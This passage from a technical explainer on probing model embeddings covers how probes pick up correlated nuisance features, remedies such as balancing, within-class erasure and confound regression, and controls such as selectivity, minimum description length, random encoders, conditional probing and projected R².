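Klein trained ten ordinary probes at each of seven layers in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using embeddings averaged over the words of each text. The methods were the difference of class means, logistic regression with penalties of various strengths, and partial least squares, which builds a probe from a few directions that vary with the label. This gave 70 probes for each model and setting. Klein trained each one on 2,000 texts in which target and nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

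At 90% agreement, the best Qwen probe for the opinion of the service had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to it, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero. Their edit sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. At 0.83, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the service score 83% of the way from one class average to the other. Some of the near-best Qwen probes had a conflict score below 0.5, so they usually gave a higher service score to a review with bad service and good food than to one with good service and bad food.

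The range was also wide in two of the other settings. On Qwen, 65 surgeon-versus-nurse probes were statistically equivalent to the best, with an AUROC near 0.998, but changing the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the occupations, depending on the probe. The range was 11% to 22% when first person was the nuisance. The effect was smallest for negation, at 3% to 12%.

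Small differences in decodability did not identify the better probes either. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between decodability and edit sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. Showing that a probe responds to its target is also not enough. Edits to the service moved the scores of all the near-best restaurant probes by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as they should, but the same probes' sensitivity to food varied from −0.10 to 0.89. All of these probes therefore had what psychologists call convergent evidence, but only some also had discriminant evidence.

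In the Amazon reviews, a correlation that existed only in the training sample was enough to make probes sensitive to an unrelated property. Negation words naturally appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein selected training reviews so that either nuisance agreed with the opinion 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Researchers who look only for nuisances that correlate with the concept in the world could therefore miss one that their own sampling introduced.

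### What balancing, selection and erasure changed

Training on balanced data removed most of the systematic effect. For the biographies and both Amazon nuisances, the average sensitivity of the near-best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. On restaurant reviews it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen and between −0.10 and 0.08 for Gemma. The probes' scores for individual reviews still changed. For Qwen, the median absolute change was 0.25 for human rewrites and 0.06 for placebo edits, though the gap is somewhat inflated because placebo edits change less of the text.

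The best AUROC on restaurant reviews with Qwen was 0.924 after balanced training and 0.966 after correlated training. Klein measured each figure on test data with the same correlation as the training data, so the higher score partly reflects the opinion of the food. The difference is therefore not evidence that balancing reduced the ability to detect the opinion of the service.

A size probe trained on balanced data can still be sensitive to colour because the directions for size and colour in the embedding may overlap. Suppose resizing a shape moves its embedding along the unit vector u, and recolouring it moves the embedding equally far along the unit vector v. In balanced data, the difference of class means points along u. Recolouring a shape then changes the score in proportion to u · v, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, while resizing changes it in proportion to u · u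 = 1. With a cosine of 0.7, edit sensitivity is 0.7 even though colour and size are uncorrelated in the data.

On the restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for service and food. These cosines predicted how sensitive the difference-of-means probes were to food, with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression can tilt away from v, and it inherited much less of the overlap on these reviews. In artificial embeddings with a weak signal, however, it inherited nearly all of the overlap, and increasing the overlap hardly changed decodability.

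When balanced training data are not available, nuisance labels on a development set (data kept apart for choosing between probes) can still help. Klein compared two ways of choosing a probe: taking the one with the highest decodability, which is the usual practice, and taking the one with the highest conflict score. The table gives edit sensitivity on test data after training at 90% agreement. For the last column, the candidates also included 35 nuisance-erased probes.

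| Setting and model | Chosen by decodability | Chosen by conflict | Chosen by conflict, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Restaurant, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Biographies, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| First person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
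| First person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Among ordinary probes, choosing by conflict lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and by 0.020 in the worst training sample. With erased probes included, the average reduction was at most 0.007. Choosing the probe with the least leakage from those with near-best decodability was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation.

To erase a nuisance, Klein takes the average difference between its two values within each class of the target, and removes those directions from the embeddings before training. In the noiseless two-axis example, red shapes are mostly large, so the average red shape overall differs from the average blue one by (1.6, 2), and erasing that direction would also damage size. Within the large shapes, and within the small ones, the difference is (0, 2), so erasing it leaves the size axis intact.

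Erasure works less cleanly on real embeddings. On Qwen, the erased probe for service still moved by a third of the class gap when only the food changed, so balanced training remains preferable where the data allow it. Where they don't, choosing among probes by conflict, with erased probes included as candidates, is an easy improvement.

### Where edits stop being clean

This approach works only for nuisances that somebody has named. A probe that passes the test for gender may still respond to the length of a biography or the prestige of the hospital it mentions, and measuring the total effect of the named nuisances puts no limit on the effect of the others. Klein therefore treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a direction measures the concept. The results also come from linear probes on two fairly small models.

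An edit can change more than the feature it targets. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but may also sharpen the opinion. After balanced training, removing negations pushed the scores slightly towards "negative", as one would expect if the edits had sharpened opinions. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted edits. They rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits and 2% to 14% of the first-person edits as wrong, because the edit had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text.

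The judges needed checking, particularly because gpt-oss-120b judged its own edits in three of the four settings. On restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs, but the filter also rejected half of the correct pairs. Klein then planted errors in accepted edits. Reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text passed both judges at most 10% of the time, while small factual changes passed 52% to 88% of the time.

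The filter affected the size of the result more than its direction. The near-best Qwen probes had sensitivities of 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 restaurant edits and 0.46 to 0.89 on the 86 accepted edits. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single sensitivity value.

For some pairs, almost no clean edits may be possible. Klein also tried a probe for toxic comments, treating mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed. For example, a sentence about discrimination against a gay couple no longer makes the same accusation if the couple is straight. The judges accepted only 13% of these edits, or 29% in the opposite direction, and Klein left the setting out of the main results.

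Edits to pictures can be more exact, especially if a program drew the pictures, but they need the same care. *CI-JEPA* (2026) compares how far an image encoder's embeddings move when an edit changes the centre of a picture, its background or its tint. Changing the centre moved them most, but changing the background or tint also moved them. This is unsurprising, because a general-purpose encoder ought to represent the background. The comparison doesn't show whether a probe trained on those embeddings would respond to the background. To find out, the researcher has to pass the edited pictures through the probe and record its score.

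### Balancing or regressing the nuisance out

Researchers who cannot collect balanced data or edit inputs often try to correct the data they have. Snoek and colleagues compared two common corrections on brain scans from 217 people, in whom brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6.

One correction discards people from the sample until brain size no longer correlates significantly with gender. It removed 46% of the sample for one kind of scan and 40% for the other. For many of the settings Snoek and colleagues tried, the classifier's performance rose, even though losing a useful clue and much of its data should have lowered it. The discarded people were disproportionately those who were hard to classify. In a simulated dataset that they picked because it showed the effect clearly, performance rose from 0.59 to 0.80, and the classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded cases but only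 20% of the retained ones.

Snoek and colleagues reject this kind of subsampling and suspect that balancing in advance has the same flaw. That seems too broad for probing, because choosing pictures at random within each of the four cells can't favour the easy ones inside a cell. It does change the mix of cells, so the balanced score will rise if large blue shapes are easier than large red ones. Reporting each cell's accuracy separately makes this visible.

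A narrower sample can itself be a problem. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting people's strength from their brains, with sex as the confound. Matching men and women on strength discards many of the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical power and leaves the model with a smaller range of strength to learn from.

The other correction, confound regression, keeps all the participants. For each coordinate of the data, it fits a line that predicts the coordinate from the nuisance, then subtracts the prediction. Many studies had done this once, on the whole dataset, before splitting it for training and testing. When Snoek and colleagues did it this way, performance on some of the scans fell significantly below chance. When the data were 1,000 coordinates of pure noise and the nuisance was perfectly correlated with the target, the classifier got every test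 case wrong.

This happens because the regression makes each coordinate's correlation with the nuisance exactly zero over the whole dataset. If the nuisance closely tracks the target, the correlation with the target is also close to zero. Any chance positive correlation in the training part must then be offset by a negative one in the test part, so whatever the classifier learns is wrong on the test part. The remedy is to fit the lines on the training part alone and use them to correct both parts. With this change, the brain scans predicted gender less well than before any correction, but still above chance. Snoek and colleagues recommend this method over the alternatives they tested.

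Even when done properly, confound regression addresses a narrower question than probing studies usually do. In the two-axis example with 90% agreement, colour predicts the size coordinate with a slope of 0.8 because red shapes are mostly large. The regression therefore replaces T with T − 0.8N. With noise of standard deviation 1, a probe on this new coordinate identifies size in 62% of pictures, down from 84%, even though the original coordinate contained no information about colour beyond its correlation with size. Recolouring a shape red now lowers the score by 1.6, while making it large raises the score by 2, so edit sensitivity is −0.8.

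If the probe still beats chance after such a correction, the embeddings carry information about size that colour can't linearly account for, but the probe is a poor detector of size. Including size in the regression and subtracting only the part due to colour avoids the damage in this example, as does erasing within classes.

Confound regression also removes only linear effects, so a nonlinear probe may recover the confound from what remains. The removal can even add information, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage*. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a likely case, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores when it should have made them worse. The paper's proposed explanation is that the removal leaked these variables into the features, which is more likely when the variables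 correlate strongly with the target and there are many features. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a rise in score after confound regression is a reason to check for leakage before crediting the encoder.

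## Choosing the probe and the baselines it must beat

Even on well-balanced data, a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the encoder learned. The probe may have learned the labels largely by itself, using the embeddings only to tell inputs apart, or the concept may have been about as easy to read from the embeddings before pretraining. Researchers test for these possibilities by changing the labels, measuring how much training the probe needs, or replacing the encoder with an untrained one.

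Most of these controls date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers were probing ELMo and BERT, two early language models, for knowledge of grammar. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the controls and still argue about what they measure.

### Random labels that a probe can only memorise

In a part-of-speech task, the probe receives the embedding of one word in a sentence and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that a probe can do well on such a task just by memorising words, even when it is tested on held-out text.

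Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise words:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, drawing each tag as often as it occurs in the real data.
2. Relabel the training and held-out text, so that "walk", for example, has the same random label wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, to predict the random labels from the same embeddings.
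4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The encoder cannot have learned the random labels in advance, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent, show how little accuracy reveals about this:

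| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

A researcher choosing by accuracy would pick one of the large probes, which beat the linear probe by 0.1 points. But those probes can also learn arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about the encoder. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help consistently. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

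A linear probe is a sensible default, but it can miss information. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. In the control task, each word was always attached to itself, the first word or the last word, and the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0%. Its extra accuracy on the real task may reflect syntax that the bilinear probe couldn't read, or a greater ability to learn the task.

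Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The probe may therefore have done better on the first layer partly because words are easier to identify from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post that accompanies the paper, says the selectivity result doesn't confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

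Control accuracy depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods tested when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when the probes being compared use the same embeddings.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses the method in its original form, giving each distinct word in MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset, a random tag. For other kinds of data, the random labels should go to whatever recurs across the training and test sets, such as the speaker in a set of recordings. Giving every picture its own random label would only test whether the probe can memorise its training set, which ordinary held-out testing already detects.

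### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Accuracy also doesn't show how much training a probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits at 90%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%.

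Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In online coding, he trains it himself from the labels he has already received:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels, with the same starting weights and the same procedure. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block, which takes the total to 0.2%.
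3. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block, and the total roughly doubles each time until Bob has all the labels.

If tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on them, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their embeddings).

The researcher does not have to build the code. They train the probe on larger and larger parts of the data, measure its loss on the next part each time, and add up the losses.

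Suppose Alice sends the size labels of 1,024 shapes in blocks. The first block has 64 labels at 1 bit each, and each later block doubles the number of labels sent so far. With one encoder's embeddings, every label after the first block takes 0.2 bits, for a total of 256 bits. With another encoder's, each label takes 0.9 bits in the second block, then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 in the next three, for a total of 416 bits. The two probes are equally good by the last block, so a researcher who looked only at the final score would see no difference. The second code is longer because the probe needed many more examples to do as well with the second encoder's embeddings.

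Voita and Titov found that accuracy was misleading on ELMo's bottom layer, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on part of speech and 96.3% on the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task, as if the vectors represented random labels better than grammar. The online code was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, or about 0.19 and 0.33 bits per label. Random labels need a longer code because the probe has to learn them word by word, whereas it can generalise the real ones from one word to another.

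On this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was longer in all ten. Code length also varied less between training runs than accuracy did. Which of ELMo's two contextual layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but the first consistently had the shorter code.

A variational code, the main alternative to online coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. On the bottom layer, the part-of-speech probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the control probe kept 214 and 137. Voita and Titov got similar results from the two codes, though Blier and Ollivier had earlier found that variational codes can greatly overestimate the description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites that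 result and uses online coding, updating the probe in batches of ten examples. Online coding is also easier to add to an ordinary probing study.

A short code shows that a probe can easily learn the labels from the embeddings, but not which property of the input the probe relied on.

### Encoders with random weights

To find out what pretraining contributed, the researcher builds a network with the same architecture and untrained weights, runs the same inputs through it, and trains the same probe on the same layer. The search over probe settings should be equally thorough. Because one set of random weights may be unusually good or bad, it is best to repeat this with several and report

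gain from pretraining = score on the trained encoder − average score on the random encoders.

Random encoders often score well because random layers mix the input without destroying it. Different words still produce different embeddings, so a probe can memorise them. The mixing also brings in information from neighbouring words, and it can even make a label easier to read, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits.

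Hewitt and Liang put untrained contextual layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% and 97.0%. This second probe's selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on ELMo's layer, so it had more scope to memorise words from the untrained network. Accuracy alone would miss this difference and suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about part of speech.

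Description length separates trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy does. In a similar experiment by Voita and Titov, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% for random layers, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits. The random layers shortened the code 62% as much as the trained layer did, just by mixing in the surrounding words. Voita and Titov say context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one, but they compare compression ratios, which make the difference look larger.

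Both experiments kept the trained word vectors, so they measured only what training the contextual layers added. Randomising the whole network, as Ray Choudhury and Kalra did with BERT, measures the effect of all the pretraining. Researchers should report which weights they randomised.

The control matters just as much for newer models. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models on data such as motion-sensor readings, given both as digits and as a plot. When asked to name the class, the models had average F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.26. Linear probes on the same models averaged 0.61 to 0.67, but probes on a model with random weights averaged 0.58.

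Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models represent far more about the data than their answers show. The random model's score weakens this conclusion, because it accounts for 79% to 94% of the gap between prompting and probing, depending on the model. With digits alone, the random model scored 0.57, while one of the trained models scored only 0.55. The evidence that pretraining helps is much stronger with plots alone, where the random model scored 0.17 and the trained models scored 0.60 to 0.68. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one random initialisation, so small differences between the random and trained models' scores are weak evidence.

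Researchers can also estimate the highest score to expect. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a separate model trained to predict the concept directly from the input as possible estimates. If that model scores 98%, a gain from 95% to 97% is two of the three points available.

### Random directions in place of concepts

A set of probes can also look useful because together they preserve most of the embedding. This is a particular problem for concept bottleneck models, which score an input for concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", then predict a class, such as a bird's species, from those scores. In the post-hoc version, the concept scores come from a small set of probes on a frozen encoder.

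In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues replaced the concept probes with random ones. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, rescaled each probe's weight vector to length 1, and trained only the final classifier. As the number of random probes grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of a classifier that used the whole embedding. Bottlenecks built from real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

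A classifier can recover a concept from arbitrary probes even if none of them measures it. Suppose an embedding consists of a size value T and a colour value N, and two arbitrary probes compute 3T + N and T − 2N. Neither measures size, but twice the first plus the second is 7T, so a classifier that receives both scores can recover size exactly. More generally, if the embeddings vary within an m-dimensional subspace, m random directions are almost certain to preserve all the information in them. So if random directions do as well as the named concepts, accuracy on the final task isn't evidence that the names are right.

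The probes therefore need testing against concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept probes on pictures that looked very different from those in the final task, which had 36 classes. The probes scored 98% on pictures like their training data and 77% on the task's pictures. A classifier trained on the probes' outputs still got every class right, but when the researchers replaced it with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier had compensated for the probes' errors.

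### The case for the most accurate probe

All this effort to restrain the probe may be misguided. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They take the aim of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a label T and an embedding R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

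H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding R is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits on enough new data, can't be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the embedding, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the embedding containing the answer.

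They also object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best probe is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, since people have to memorise words to learn a language. Instead, they compare the embedding with a simplified version of itself, such as one that keeps only the word's identity, and call the difference in mutual information the gain. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity, both in theory and in experiments.

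According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on an input can add information about a label. If every sentence also gets a different embedding, the computation loses no information. BERT's embeddings of a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. So would the embeddings of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the encoder.

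Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in 11 languages, and tried 50 probe configurations for each estimate. BERT provided more information about part of speech in only five languages. Its estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits in English, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and −0.06 bits in Basque. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's embedding determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had failed to learn from the available data how to extract everything the embeddings contained.

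The results therefore reflect how easily a probe can extract the information, even though the theory is about how much information is present. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

### Information that a limited reader can use

A powerful probe can be misleading. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares it to a neural network that finds cats in a camera's photographs, which few people would take as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise cats. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Decrypting it makes the topic far easier to find without adding mutual information, and an encoder can do the same for a concept.

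*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by limiting the reader to a chosen family of functions V, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R)

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that probes in the family V can reach when predicting the concept Y without the embedding. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information, and under suitable restrictions on V it becomes R². Computation can increase usable information, so a trained encoder's output can have more of it about a concept than the encoder's input does.

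*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which compares representations using usable information, notes that an embedding generally provides a different amount of it about a concept than the concept provides about the embedding. R² showed the same asymmetry in Kutluozen and colleagues' drawn scenes.

Choosing a probe means making an assumption about what will use the embedding. If a monitor will use a linear score, the probe should be linear. A linear probe also suits a claim about what the next layer can easily access, since that layer usually starts by multiplying the embedding by a weight matrix. If the claim is only that the information is still present somewhere in the network, a more powerful probe is appropriate. Belinkov describes a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probe complexities, which shows readers how much a result depends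 on the choice of probe.

Usable information also helps with baselines that share information with the embedding. Suppose the word itself determines the part of speech in 95% of cases, and an embedding contains the answer only for the other 5%. A probe on the embedding alone will do much worse than one on word identity, so subtracting the baseline's score from the embedding's gives a negative result, even though the embedding contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

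Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One receives B joined to the embedding R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional score = performance on [B; R] − performance on [B; 0]

If performance is the negative of the average loss in bits, this estimates I_V(R → Y | B), the usable information about the label that the embedding adds to the baseline.

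Conditional probing helped with the question about ELMo's layers that selectivity had reopened. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the baseline, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was therefore information that the word vectors already contained.

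In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack also lasted into deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the results. Conditioning makes the most difference where the baseline already predicts much of the label and the encoder gradually discards the information behind those predictions.

### Probes that learn from neighbouring words

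Researchers often give a probe only one word's embedding at a time so that it can't infer the grammar from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, show that this precaution is only partly effective, because a word's embedding also contains information about the words around it. They trained small probes to predict the surrounding words from a single BERT embedding, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes predicted the next word with 62.3% accuracy and the previous word with 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away.

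A probe could therefore predict grammatical labels from a compressed copy of the neighbouring words, even if the encoder had never represented grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. They don't show that probes actually work this way, but they argue that the usual controls can't rule it out:

- In a control task, the random label depends only on the word itself. A probe can do badly on it and still rely on the neighbours in the real task.
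- Fixed word vectors contain nothing about the neighbours, so an embedding can beat them by including the neighbours alone.
- A random encoder does mix in the neighbours, but training may have made them easier to read without adding any grammar.

The hypothesis could also explain why probes for parts of speech do best on BERT's lower layers and probes for relations across the sentence do best further up. The next word is easiest to recover at layer 3 and words two positions away at layer 6, so the probe results may simply reflect which neighbours each layer preserves best. Many researchers took those results as a sign that BERT processes language in the order of a traditional grammatical pipeline.

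Limiting the training data didn't solve the problem. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words. With up to 1,024 training examples, BERT's fixed word vectors did better than its sixth layer, which did better only with more data. Simple cues, such as the word "the", are easier to learn from the fixed vectors. Embedding size also affected the results. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers, half as many as its contextual layers. Joining each vector to a copy of itself added no information, but the probe learned faster, and the word vectors then outperformed the first contextual layer up to about 2,000 examples. Comparisons based on small training sets, including online codes, should therefore use representations with the same number of dimensions.

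Conditional probing can partly test the context-only hypothesis if the baseline includes the fixed vectors of the neighbouring words. Any gain over that baseline then comes from something a linear probe can't read directly from those vectors. That could be grammar, but it could also be a useful combination of words that the encoder computed for another purpose.

### A nuisance that passes every control

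The controls also fail to detect when a probe relies on other nuisance variables. Suppose an encoder represents a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the food but not of the service. The two opinions agree in 90% of the reviews, and each is favourable in half of them. A probe for the opinion of the service can then score 90% by detecting the opinion of the food.

Suppose also that the embeddings don't identify the restaurant, that an untrained network can't tell good reviews from bad ones, and that a review's length is unrelated to the opinions. The controls would give these results:

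| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Control task with a random label for each restaurant | 50%, so selectivity is 40 points |
| Online code | About 0.47 bits per label once the probe has learned the pattern, compared with 1 bit without embeddings |
| Random encoder | 50%, so the gain from pretraining is 40 points |
| Conditional probing with length as the baseline | 0.53 bits gained |
| Conditional probing with the opinion of the food as the baseline | 0 bits gained |

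Every result except the last would normally count in the encoder's favour. The description length could even lead a researcher to choose the wrong encoder. If another encoder did represent service, but so noisily that a probe could read it correctly only 80% of the time, its labels would take about 0.72 bits each to encode.

The controls miss the problem because the encoder learned the opinion of the food, and the probe can extract it without memorising anything. Selectivity, description length and random encoders all measure how much a score depends on learned, easily extracted information, but they don't test whether that information is about the target concept.

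Conditional probing exposes this case only because the researcher thought of the opinion of the food and had labels for it. Even then, the result describes the embedding, not the original probe. If an encoder represents both opinions, conditioning on food will correctly show that the embedding adds information about service, but a probe trained on the embedding alone, with reviews where the two opinions are correlated, may still rely heavily on food. Testing the probe itself requires edits that change only the opinion of the food.

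Labels produced by another model can introduce the same problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the true labels before training concept probes on them. The probes' predictions matched these noisy labels only 75% of the time but matched the true labels 98% of the time, because random errors tend to cancel out. When CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, supplied the labels, the predictions matched the training labels 79% of the time but were correct only 56% of the time. CLIP's errors were correlated with the embeddings, so the probes could learn them. A control that uses the same labels can't detect this, so a study with machine-made labels needs a sample that people have checked.

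## Isolating the concept subspace before measuring linear structure

Even a probe that responds only to its target concept doesn't show how the encoder arranges several concepts together. In linear factorization, the encoder adds one fixed vector for "large" and another for "red", so a large red shape gets both:

embedding = overall mean + u(size) + u(colour) + …

The version of dSprites that Uselis and colleagues use has six concepts with 49 values in total, so this arrangement would need only 49 vectors to account for the embeddings of all 180,000 combinations. An encoder could instead give every combination its own unrelated embedding.

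The usual measure, raw R², is the share of the embeddings' variance that these sums explain. Unrelated information lowers it, as it did with the textured backgrounds earlier. Suppose an embedding consists of three numbers: size a (+1 for large, −1 for small), colour b (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and the brightness of the background, which is independent of both and has a variance of 8. Size and colour each have a variance of 1 and combine by exact addition, yet the raw R² is only (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 8) = 0.2, whereas it would be 1 without the brightness.

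A pretrained network may encode much besides the concepts under study, so in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reported raw R² only for networks they had trained themselves. Their 2026 method, projected R², is meant to remove the other information before measuring linear structure.

### How to compute projected R²

The method has five steps:

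1. Train a linear probe for each concept. This gives one weight vector for each concept value, such as "red" or "large".
2. Stack the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and project every embedding onto the probe span, the subspace that these vectors span. The projection matrix is P = W⁺W, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.
3. Whiten the projected embeddings by finding their main directions of variation and rescaling each one to a variance of 1.
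4. Subtract the overall mean, then average the embeddings of all pictures that share a concept value. The average over the red pictures is the factor for "red".
5. Predict each embedding z by adding the factors u for its concept values, and compute

projected R² = 1 − Σ‖z − Σu‖² / Σ‖z‖²,

where the outer sums run over all pictures and z is the projected, whitened and centred embedding.

In the example, the probes for size and colour put their weights on the first two numbers, so the projection drops brightness and the projected R² is 1. On dSprites, the probe span has at most 49 dimensions, while a DINOv3-B/16 embedding has 768.

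Averaging recovers the right factors only if every combination is equally common. If most red shapes are large, the average red embedding also contains much of the effect of size. Uselis and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet-AO, where each picture's caption is an adjective and a noun. They had 3,243 pictures for 6,400 possible pairs, so at least 49% of the pairs had no picture. They therefore estimated all the factors together by least squares, which separates the adjective's contribution from the noun's.

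### What whitening changes

Without whitening, one concept that moves the embedding a long way can dominate the score. Suppose the probe span has two directions. The first has a variance of 99, all due to size, and the second is noise with a variance of 1. The sums explain 99% of the variance even though the span contains nothing about colour. After whitening, both directions count equally and the score is 0.5. In general, the whitened score is the share of variance that the sums explain in each direction of the probe span, averaged over the directions.

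Uselis and colleagues illustrate this with three artificial embeddings of two concepts in two dimensions:

| Embedding | R² before whitening | R² after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum of the two concepts | 1 | 1 |
| Partly additive, with noise smaller than the effect of the first concept | 0.813 | 0.509 |
| No information about the second concept | 0.991 | 0.564 |

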